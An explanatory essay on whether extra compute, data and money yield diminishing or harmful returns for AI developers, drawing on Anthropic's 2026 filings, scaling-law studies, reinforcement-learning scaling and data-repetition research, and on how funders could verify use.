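# Extra Compute, Data and Funding for AI Developers: Diminishing Returns, Harmful Returns and Verification

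## What developers do with extra compute, data and money

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build models, which are large programs that learn their behaviour from examples, with few hand-written rules. Training a model, testing it and running it for users all take computing power, or compute. People in the field measure compute in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or money, and the amounts have grown very quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Governments also pay for compute, through national programmes with their own aims.

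It is still unclear how much another billion dollars would add. A laboratory may run out of good experiments before it uses all its chips. It may also produce results faster than anyone can check them, and extra compute can then do damage.

### Three uses of the same chips

Capability research is the work of making the next model better. It includes the large training run, in which chips adjust a model's billions of internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit the training data, and the many small runs in which researchers test ideas beforehand. It also includes a growing amount of in-house use, in which existing models write code for the researchers.

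Safety researchers test whether a model deceives its users, helps with weapons or escapes correction, and look for ways to train it not to. They need the same chips as capability researchers, because they must run the model to test it and often train altered copies. The two kinds of research overlap, since training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and also easier to sell.

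The third use is serving customers, which engineers call inference. Each question a user asks a model occupies chips for a few seconds, and a long programming task can occupy them for hours.

Developers can move much of their capacity from one use to another. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and assigns it wherever it is most productive. Chip time used to serve customers is therefore unavailable for research. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, argues that developers dislike giving customers a rising share of compute, since a company that uses most of its compute to serve them has in effect decided that better models are no longer worth the investment. He thinks revenue matters largely because it persuades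 investors to fund more training.

Developers also need data. They train models first on huge collections of text, code and images, and then on smaller sets produced specifically for training, such as worked answers from paid experts, people's ratings of a model's replies, and programming tasks with tests that a correct solution must pass. They spend money on data by licensing it, by paying people to produce it, and by buying compute to run existing models that write practice problems and filter out bad text. For a model of a given size, training on twice as much data takes about twice as much compute, so a developer who gets much more of only one may not be able to do much with it.

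### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. Anthropic came closest when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed a registration statement (an S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results.

Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure for all uses in the first half of 2026. It reported a "cost of revenue", roughly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, of $2.38 billion. Any more detailed breakdown is an outside estimate. The most careful one, in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, treats the cost of revenue as an upper limit on the compute that served customers, presumably because that figure can include other expenses too.

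| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | Anthropic |
| Cost of revenue (serving paying customers) | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | Anthropic |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn | Tom's Hardware estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn | Tom's Hardware estimate |
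| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% | Tom's Hardware calculation |

The Financial Times reached a similar figure, with about 25% of capacity going to paying customers, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*. Both figures may well come from the same accounts, so the second adds little confidence.

Anthropic's ceiling fell from 44% to 27% in a year, while Dwarkesh believes that the industry is moving the other way. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to inference, and guesses that the share is now around half or above. Scarcity may partly explain Anthropic's fall. Anthropic says in the filing that it has operated in a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", so the 27% reflects what the company chose to give customers, who would have taken more.

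None of these figures separates safety research from capability research. Both are counted as research and development, so outsiders can't use the figures to work out what fraction of the company's compute goes to safety research.

### How money becomes compute

Anthropic's money comes from customers, investors and lenders, and several of its suppliers fill more than one of these roles. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* describes the arrangement, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reading of the filing. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and both companies rent computing capacity to Anthropic and sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Google has committed a further $20 billion that depends on performance targets. Lenders fund Anthropic indirectly, through a company set up to borrow money, buy chips with it and rent them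 to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal of this kind raised $35 billion.

The share sale in November added about $79.4 billion before fees, based on Anthropic's (2026) statement that it was selling 956,351,354 shares at $83. Press reports put the proceeds at $81.3 billion, which includes shares sold by existing holders. A private placement raised another $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All six make chips or rent out computing capacity, so some of that money will probably return to them as payment for compute.

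A developer can rent capacity from a cloud company for several years, rent it at short notice, or lease chips and install them in data centres that it chooses. Anthropic does all three, and its commitments to future purchases and leases stand at about $895.4 billion. Short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, Anthropic says in a passage quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In the same passage, Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. Dwarkesh illustrates the premium with a deal in which Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, about double the going hourly rate.

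When chip time becomes more expensive, the return on each dollar can fall even if the return on each hour of chip time stays the same.

### The frontier developers' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 10% to 15%, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The author calls these estimates more tentative than Epoch AI's usual data. If they are right, more money could get these developers more chips rather than only push up the price.

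These shares are based on H100 equivalents. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100 equivalent by dividing the number of 8-bit operations per second it can theoretically perform by the figure for Nvidia's H100. This measures installed capacity but not utilisation, the share of that capacity in use.

OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. The world total is less certain because nobody knows how long chips wait between sale and first use. Assuming a lag of one quarter gives about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation, while assuming two quarters gives about 12 million. This difference accounts for most of the spread in estimates of OpenAI's share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which describes a later and more formal model, gives a central estimate of 1.74 million for OpenAI, with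 a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gives 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic, over a million, is less reliable because it relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity.

Developers can still increase their share of the world's compute, though perhaps not for long. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If two developers with a combined 20% of the world's compute kept growing at OpenAI's rate, and the world's total kept growing threefold, they would hold 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world makes chips and data centres.

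### Marginal, diminishing and harmful returns

The average return on a resource is everything it has produced divided by the amount used, while the marginal return is what one more unit adds. Someone deciding whether to supply another unit needs the marginal figure but usually has only the average.

Suppose a laboratory receives compute in equal blocks, and we can measure the value of its work in millions of dollars, after subtracting the cost of any errors and harms but not the cost of the compute.

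| Blocks of compute | Total value | Average per block | Added by the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 160 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 180 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | 160 | 40 | −20 |

The second and third blocks each add less than the one before, so returns are diminishing but still positive. The fourth block is harmful. It might yield 10 more in good results, but also a batch of faulty ones that nobody has time to check and that cost 30 to put right, a net loss of 20. The average return per block is still 40, so a funder who looked only at the average would pay for a fifth. If each block costs 30, the third is already a bad purchase because it adds only 20, but it does no harm. People who argue about AI spending often confuse "not worth the money" with "harmful".

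Anthropic's accounts allow a rough real-world version, with revenue as the return. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that the company's compute spending fell from 251% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue per dollar of compute therefore rose from 40 cents to $2.08. It dropped to about $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $16.96 billion and compute of about $9.86 billion. The marginal figure fell much more. Each extra dollar of compute spending came with a little over $3 of extra revenue between the first and second quarters of 2026, but only about $1.25 between the second and third.

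That doesn't show the effect of compute on sales, because most of the compute went to research, which earns revenue later, if at all. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and contract discounts also took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue growth. The extra capacity cost more per unit. The average return still looked fine, but the return on the added compute got much worse, and the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

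Revenue is also only one measure of the return on a developer's compute. A government may instead measure it by what the state can do with the models. In February 2026, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its technology. By that government's measure, compute returns less if the armed forces cannot use the resulting models freely, even if those models serve commercial customers well. Courts have since split on the designation, and both sides are appealing.

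A third measure is benefit to the public, net of risk, and by this measure extra compute can do more harm than good. In its amended filing, Anthropic warned that it may "imminently" reach its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. That is good news for shareholders about the return on research compute, but someone who thinks safety work is already behind could conclude that the acceleration makes more research compute harmful. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the listing to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" until there is confidence in their safety, whatever the business pressure. Keeping that promise would sometimes mean turning down compute that pays for itself.

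### Absorptive capacity

How soon returns fall depends partly on how fast the resource arrives. The amount of additional resource an organisation can use productively in a given time is usually called its absorptive capacity. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal popularised the term in a 1990 paper in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, where they used it more narrowly to mean a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so a company that does its own research also learns more from other people's research.

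Absorbing funding differs from absorbing knowledge in two ways. A firm uses up money and chip time, but not the knowledge it absorbs. The amount of funding a firm can absorb also depends on how quickly it has to spend it. A laboratory that could make good use of ten billion dollars over five years might waste half of it if it spent it all in one. In both cases, how much a firm can absorb depends on what it already has, above all experienced people.

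At the end of September 2026 Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, but it was still short of compute. Much of that money was already committed, but cash was clearly not the constraint that quarter. Chips take time to arrive, and Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Staff may be a second limit. The newsletter thezvi cites a headcount of about 5,300 from the filing, which works out to roughly $7.4 million of compute a year per employee, including lawyers and sales staff. The ratio alone can't show whether that is too much, because the compute that serves customers needs little of researchers' attention.

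### Two senses of verification

A funder who worries about low or harmful returns will want to verify something, and the word covers two quite different jobs.

Checking results means finding out whether a model or a piece of research performs as its score indicates or its author claims. For example, Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. An outsider could check this by giving both models the same tasks, confirming that the answers are equally good, and comparing the bills.

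Verifying use means finding out, from outside the developer, whether compute or money went to the agreed purpose. Suppose a foundation pays a developer for a million chip-hours of safety research. To check that the chips did that work, the foundation would need a record of the workloads from a source it has reason to trust. Good safety papers would not be proof, since the developer might have written them with less compute and used the rest to train a product. Financial accounts would not help much either. Anthropic's interim figures are unaudited, and even a full audit would show only what the company paid for, not what the chips computed.

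## How fast returns to training compute fall

Researchers have measured the return on training compute more carefully than the return on anything else a developer buys. Most of the measurements concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers calculate the model's loss, or prediction error, by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then averaging over many tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

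### Two formulas and two meanings of "half the error"

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell with compute along a simple curve:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, and C is the least compute needed to reach it with a well-chosen model size. C₀ is a fitted constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. The exponent, 0.050, is an elasticity, so 1% more compute lowers the loss by about 0.05%.

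Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord centered his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) on that number. He argued that the scaling laws, which the industry cites as a reason to spend more, describe very poor returns.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a different formula, now usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they built with it:

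L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A (406.4) and B (410.7) are fitted constants. E, about 1.69, is a floor on the loss. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because most sentences could continue in several ways. The loss above this floor is the reducible error.

Halving the second term takes about 7.7 times the parameters (2^(1/0.34)), and halving the third takes about 11.9 times the tokens (2^(1/0.28)). Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so halving the reducible error by halving both terms takes about 90 times the compute.

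The 2020 formula's figure of a million times the compute is for halving the total loss. The 2022 formula's figure of ninety is for halving only the reducible part. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With unrounded exponents, the 2022 formula gives it a loss of about 1.92, of which only 0.23 is reducible. Ninety times the compute would bring the total down to about 1.81, a cut of 6%, while the 2020 formula predicts a 20% cut for the same increase. The 2022 formula is therefore more pessimistic for a model of this size. It also rules out halving the total loss with any amount of compute, because about 1.69 of the loss is irreducible.

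In both formulas, the loss keeps falling as compute grows, so any harmful return to extra compute has to come from something the loss doesn't measure.

### Why the formulas differ, and how firm the numbers are

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the gap between the exponents to three choices in the 2020 study. The study had no floor term, left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers (the embeddings), and used models small enough for that omission to matter. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla law and analysed them as if repeating the 2020 study. They got exponents of 0.066 and 0.069, not far from the 0.057 they took as the 2020 result.

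Including a floor in the fit can by itself change the exponent a lot. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives an example in which the same data yield an exponent of 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one, and the fit with a floor matches the data much more closely. By those exponents, "halving the error" takes 31,000 times the compute without a floor and about 320 times with one.

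The two studies also reached different conclusions about how to divide compute between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both by the same factor. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, was trained on over four times as much text, and did better on a large range of tasks. Part of the apparently poor return on compute had therefore come from giving too much of it to model size and too little to data.

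Researchers have since refitted the Chinchilla law several times. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) replaced the formula with a more flexible statistical fit. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) derived an exponent from theory and checked it against several families of models.

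| Source | Exponent on compute | Cut in error from 10× compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (total error) | 0.050 | 11% | about 1,000,000× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (reducible error) | 0.154 | 30% | about 90× |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (reducible error) | 0.16 | 31% | about 76× |
| Liu and Gore (reducible error) | 0.167 | 32% | 64× |
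| Besiroglu and colleagues (reducible error) | 0.178 | 34% | about 49× |

The last two columns are calculated from the exponents. The refits agree fairly well, but three of the last four rows are based at least partly on the same Chinchilla training runs, and the other uses those runs as a check.

The advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data is more robust than the estimates of how much compute it takes to halve the reducible error. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, and that this hardly changed the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. But when they deliberately shifted every parameter count up or down by a constant, the exponent on model size ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. If the data exponent stays at the value Besiroglu and colleagues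 estimated, halving the reducible error would take from about 30 to over 200 times the compute.

The floor is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues put it at 1.82, which is 0.12 above the original estimate. That difference is about half of the reducible error the original fit left for Chinchilla. If the floor is that close, large enough compute budgets lead to the situation that *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes, in which the floor makes up nearly all of the loss and every way of using the compute works about equally well.

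Extrapolating these curves very far beyond the data is risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law fits its own data well but predicts poorly when fitted to small runs and tested on runs with 50 times the compute. But OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer that fits a curve to its own models and data may predict much better than an outsider using a general formula.

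### Small cuts in error can still matter

Loss is an average over every token, including many that have little to do with what a model can do. A model that learns arithmetic gets better at predicting only the small share of tokens that depend on it, so its average loss barely falls. Customers may care far more about that skill than about the rest of the improvement in loss.

Tasks with many steps also change the picture. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If each round of extra compute halves the chance of a mistake at each step, the gains look like this:

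| Success at each step | Gain at each step | Success at the whole job | Gain on the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | – | 1% | – |
| 90% | 10 points | 12% | 11 points |
| 95% | 5 points | 36% | 24 points |
| 97.5% | 2.5 points | 60% | 24 points |
| 98.75% | 1.25 points | 78% | 17 points |

The gain on each step halves every time, but the gain on the whole job more than doubles before shrinking. A model would do better than this if it could correct its own mistakes, and worse if its early mistakes made later ones more likely.

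Economic value has thresholds as well. A program that does one job in eight correctly may save no time, because someone has to check every job. If it gets three in five right, it may be worth paying for. So revenue can rise steeply while loss falls slowly, or stay flat through a long stretch of steady technical gains.

### A steady index and a nearly saturated test

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen at a constant rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. That comes to about 28 points through September 2026. People who think AI progress is running into diminishing returns have to explain why this rise hasn't slowed.

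The index plots capability against time, while a marginal return is the capability gained per unit of added compute. Suppose a developer starts with one unit of compute, increases it fourfold a year, as OpenAI has, and keeps pace with the index by gaining 14 points a year. The first year's gain takes three more units, and the second year's takes twelve more. The index still rises in a straight line, but the points gained per added unit fall by three quarters in a year. Even this calculation overstates the return to compute, because it attributes the gains from better algorithms to the extra chips.

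A scaling law would lead us to expect roughly a straight line. If compute multiplies by the same factor each year, the reducible error shrinks by the same percentage each year, so an index on which equal percentage cuts count as equal steps would climb steadily. Epoch AI concludes, optimistically, that exponentially growing investment can keep producing large advances. Ord's more pessimistic conclusion, that each advance costs several times as much as the last, follows from the same curve.

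The choice of scale also affects whether progress appears to accelerate. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, one of its measures was the evaluation group METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon because it rises in an approximately straight line, while the horizon in hours curves sharply upwards. Whether 14 points on the ECI are worth as much in 2026 as in 2024 depends on what people do with the models.

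A single benchmark can mislead in the other direction. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (December 2025) estimated that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one to two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and concluded that scale alone won't lead to human-level AI.

His figure comes from an S-shaped curve anchored on two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, that levels off near 95%. A model that scores 90% on this curve has only five points left to gain, so its gains must become tiny however much it improves. On a harder test, the same model could go from 10% to 40%. Some of the last few points may also depend on faulty questions. Percentage points also understate progress within the test, since a model that goes from 90% to 95% gains five points but makes half as many mistakes.

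Shukla also uses 0.34 as the exponent on compute, although Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to model size. His error therefore falls by 54% for each tenfold increase in compute, instead of the 30% their formula gives, so his curve probably reaches its ceiling too early. His estimate is decent evidence that MMLU-Pro is no longer a useful measure of the best models, but weak evidence of how much those models can still improve.

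### Do the biggest spenders keep their lead?

If each further unit of compute adds less, a developer that vastly outspends everyone else might end up only slightly ahead. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) models this idea. A "meek" developer has $1,000 to train each new model. A leader starts with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. For both, chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make the same compute 2.8 times as effective. Both train on the same kind of text, and their losses follow the Chinchilla law.

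The leader's advantage first grows and then shrinks. With these numbers, the formula gives a gap in loss that peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. By the tenth year, the leader spends about $336 million on a model, 336,000 times the meek budget, and the gap has fallen to about 0.09. With the 2020 study's exponent of 0.057, the gap would peak after about ten years.

But under the same formula, the gap measured in time grows. After ten years the meek developer's model is as good as the one the leader had after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind. After twenty years it is almost ten years behind. On an index where the frontier climbs 14 points a year, it would fall nearly seven points further behind every year. The two models do converge in loss, but whether that matters depends on whether the last small differences in loss matter.

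Gundlach and colleagues offer several reasons to think that loss tracks what people care about. They convert loss into scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and find that the scores also converge. However, their fitted curve has a ceiling of 80%, so the scores of any two improving models would eventually converge. They also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. By their formula, the judge would need about 13 tokens for a loss gap of 0.20 and about 30 for a gap of 0.09. Human readers would need far more, but an ideal judge could still easily tell the two models apart after ten years.

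The whole argument assumes a fixed objective, predicting text from a distribution that never changes. Developers now also train models on problems chosen to suit the models' current ability and on text that other models have written, and the paper leaves open whether its analysis applies there. It also raises competition as an exception. In a race or a trading market, a tiny advantage can win most of the time, so a small difference in loss might decide the outcome.

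The paper's own evidence is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to run, the best one has been catching up with the best model at any price. But the main argument is about training budgets rather than running costs. The paper had to use parameter counts as a stand-in for training budgets, and these counts exist only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run. Among those models, the gap was constant or growing, and the paper calls the data inconclusive.

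People often cite the short lag of open-weight models as a better test, but I think it is weak evidence either way. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months, or roughly 3.5 points on the ECI at the current rate, and that estimate is now a year old.

The leading open-weight developers are also not meek in the paper's sense. They spend far more than $1,000, raise their budgets every year, and can train on the output of the best closed models. The paper's formula implies that a developer whose budget never grows will have a longer lag each year. If the lag stayed at a few months, that would suggest that the followers' resources, or their access to other people's methods, are growing about as fast as the leaders'.

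### Better algorithms lower the curve

Algorithmic progress is the main answer to Ord's pessimism. Developers need less than a millionfold increase in chips if better methods supply part of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues take their figure of 2.8 times a year from a 2024 study of language models, which found that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months.

In the formula, a method that makes compute go 2.8 times as far cuts the reducible error by 15% at every level of compute (2.8^−0.155 is about 0.85). The exponent stays the same, so the next halving still takes about 90 times the compute. If algorithms improved by that much each year, they alone would halve the reducible error in a little over four years. With the growth in hardware and spending that the paper assumes for the leader, halving it would take about 20 months.

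After such an improvement, an extra chip also lowers the loss by 15% less than it would have before, because less reducible error remains. A better algorithm reduces the compute needed to reach any given target, but it doesn't by itself raise the marginal return on compute, at least when we measure that return as a reduction in loss.

Liu and Gore argue that the exponent may be fixed for the current kind of model. In their account, the reducible error has three parts, which are inversely proportional to the model's width, its depth, and the cube root of the amount of training data. To halve all three, a developer must double the width and depth, which takes eight times the parameters because the parameter count grows with the square of the width, and use eight times the data. Together these require 64 times the compute. They argue that changes to the design or the data mostly alter the constants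 in front of each term rather than the exponents, but they present this account as a hypothesis that needs more testing. The more common view is that the exponents come from patterns in the data, in which case different data could make the curve steeper.

Better methods also lower the price of using a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of nine each year, the slowest of the rates Epoch AI measured in 2025. Customers benefit, but developers have little time to earn back what they spent on training, because rivals will soon offer the same capability for much less.

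### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning and into running finished models, and the pre-training formulas don't cover either use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The compute a finished model uses to answer is called run-time compute. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they write out long working before they reply.

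The clearest evidence that reasoning improves models comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year, while the overall frontier rose by 14. The difference probably overstates the effect of reasoning, because developers moved their best people and most of their effort to reasoning models.

Returns to run-time compute and to reinforcement learning compute follow different curves. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord read the slopes off charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model, on a mathematics competition for school students. Raising the score from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much run-time compute, or roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Because reinforcement learning started from a small base, the first large increases used little compute compared with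 pre-training, but later ones use much more.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using over 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that as compute increases, performance follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at a ceiling. Most design choices changed how quickly a model approached the ceiling, much as better algorithms lower the pre-training curve without changing its shape. But some training recipes had higher ceilings than others, so in reinforcement learning a better method can sometimes raise performance beyond what more compute alone could reach.

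A developer pays for training once, but it pays for run-time compute, such as longer reasoning, with every answer. If $1 billion of extra training improved a model as much as $1 of extra reasoning per task, training would be cheaper only after a billion tasks. For a few very valuable problems, longer reasoning can be a better use of money even when its returns are falling steeply.

Returns to longer reasoning may also diminish, however. Gundlach and colleagues describe a model in which doubling run-time compute makes up for halving training compute, and vice versa, so returns to both would then diminish in the same way. They also cite a May 2025 projection by Josh You that progress in reasoning models would slow significantly. The ECI shows no such slowdown through September 2026, but spending has kept growing, so we can't tell from the index how much of that progress each extra dollar bought.

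## When more data stops helping or does damage

The Chinchilla law assumes that any extra training text is new and of the same kind as the rest. A developer that runs short of such text can reuse old text, include pages it used to reject, or have a model write more. All three usually improve the model being trained less than new text would, and sometimes they make it worse.

Even new text has diminishing returns. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum essay, plausibly attributes this to the huge number of individually rare things in the world. Once a model has learned what appears once every hundred billion tokens, it has to learn what appears once every trillion, and it takes ten times as much text to include those things equally often.

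### When public text might run out

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites statistics from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that show web text growing roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. Demand for training text should therefore eventually exceed supply, but forecasts of the date have a poor record. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) quoted an estimate that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. In 2025, the developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout disclosed training sets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens, respectively.

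*Slowdown After 2028* puts the date at around 2029. It projected that the largest training runs of 2026 would use about 4 × 10^27 operations. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would need about 115 trillion tokens. But many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. The essay estimates that a very sparse one does best with about 240 tokens per active parameter. That raises the requirement to 400 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 240 trillion in the unfiltered Common Crawl archive before 2023. A run of the size projected for 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion.

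The figure of 240 is a guess, made by multiplying a ratio measured on one model by a factor measured on others. A lower ratio or slower growth in compute would push the date back, and better methods could too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists research on both sides, including an argument that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. If so, data may never become the bottleneck.

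### What a second pass is worth

Developers can stretch their text by training on it several times. Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, to measure what this costs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss ended only 0.5% above that of an identical model that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted this formula to their results:

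D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of new text that would have the same effect.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent in new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U | 1 × U |
| 4 | 4 × U | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 16 × U | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 40 × U | 14.9 × U |
| No limit | No limit | 16 × U |

Under this formula, extra passes eventually stop helping but never do harm. In the actual runs, though, models that made 44 passes got worse partway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues left this out of the formula because they expected suitable training settings to prevent it.

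In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) estimate that repeated text loses value sooner than the 2023 formula predicts. They compared each model trained on repeated text with one trained on the same text once and one trained only on new text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula puts that point at about 25 passes.

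In Chai and Xiong's fitted curves for 500 million unique tokens, loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. Beyond that point, more compute raises the loss, whether it goes into a larger model or more passes. The repeated run also ended up worse in about a quarter of the cases where they could compare it with a single pass over the same text.

Larger models tolerate less repetition if the amount of text stays fixed. The best number of passes through the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew in step with the model, the best number hardly changed. These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger ones. Still, a developer that receives more compute but no more text should expect the benefit of repetition to run out after fewer passes.

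The other cheap way to get more training data is to accept lower-quality text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly on noisy datasets, so a developer with a clean collection may lose little by relaxing its filters, while one with a noisy collection can do better by repeating its filtered text. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* points to one of their tests, in which two passes over the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia beat one pass over the whole. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of data, even for tasks in ordinary language.

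### More pre-training, worse finished model

After pre-training, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or handles images. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which extra pre-training text made the fine-tuned model worse.

Researchers took snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, at different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each one on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the snapshot at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on reasoning and question-answering tests. It scored about the same as the snapshot at 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pre-training had not improved the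 fine-tuned model on these tests.

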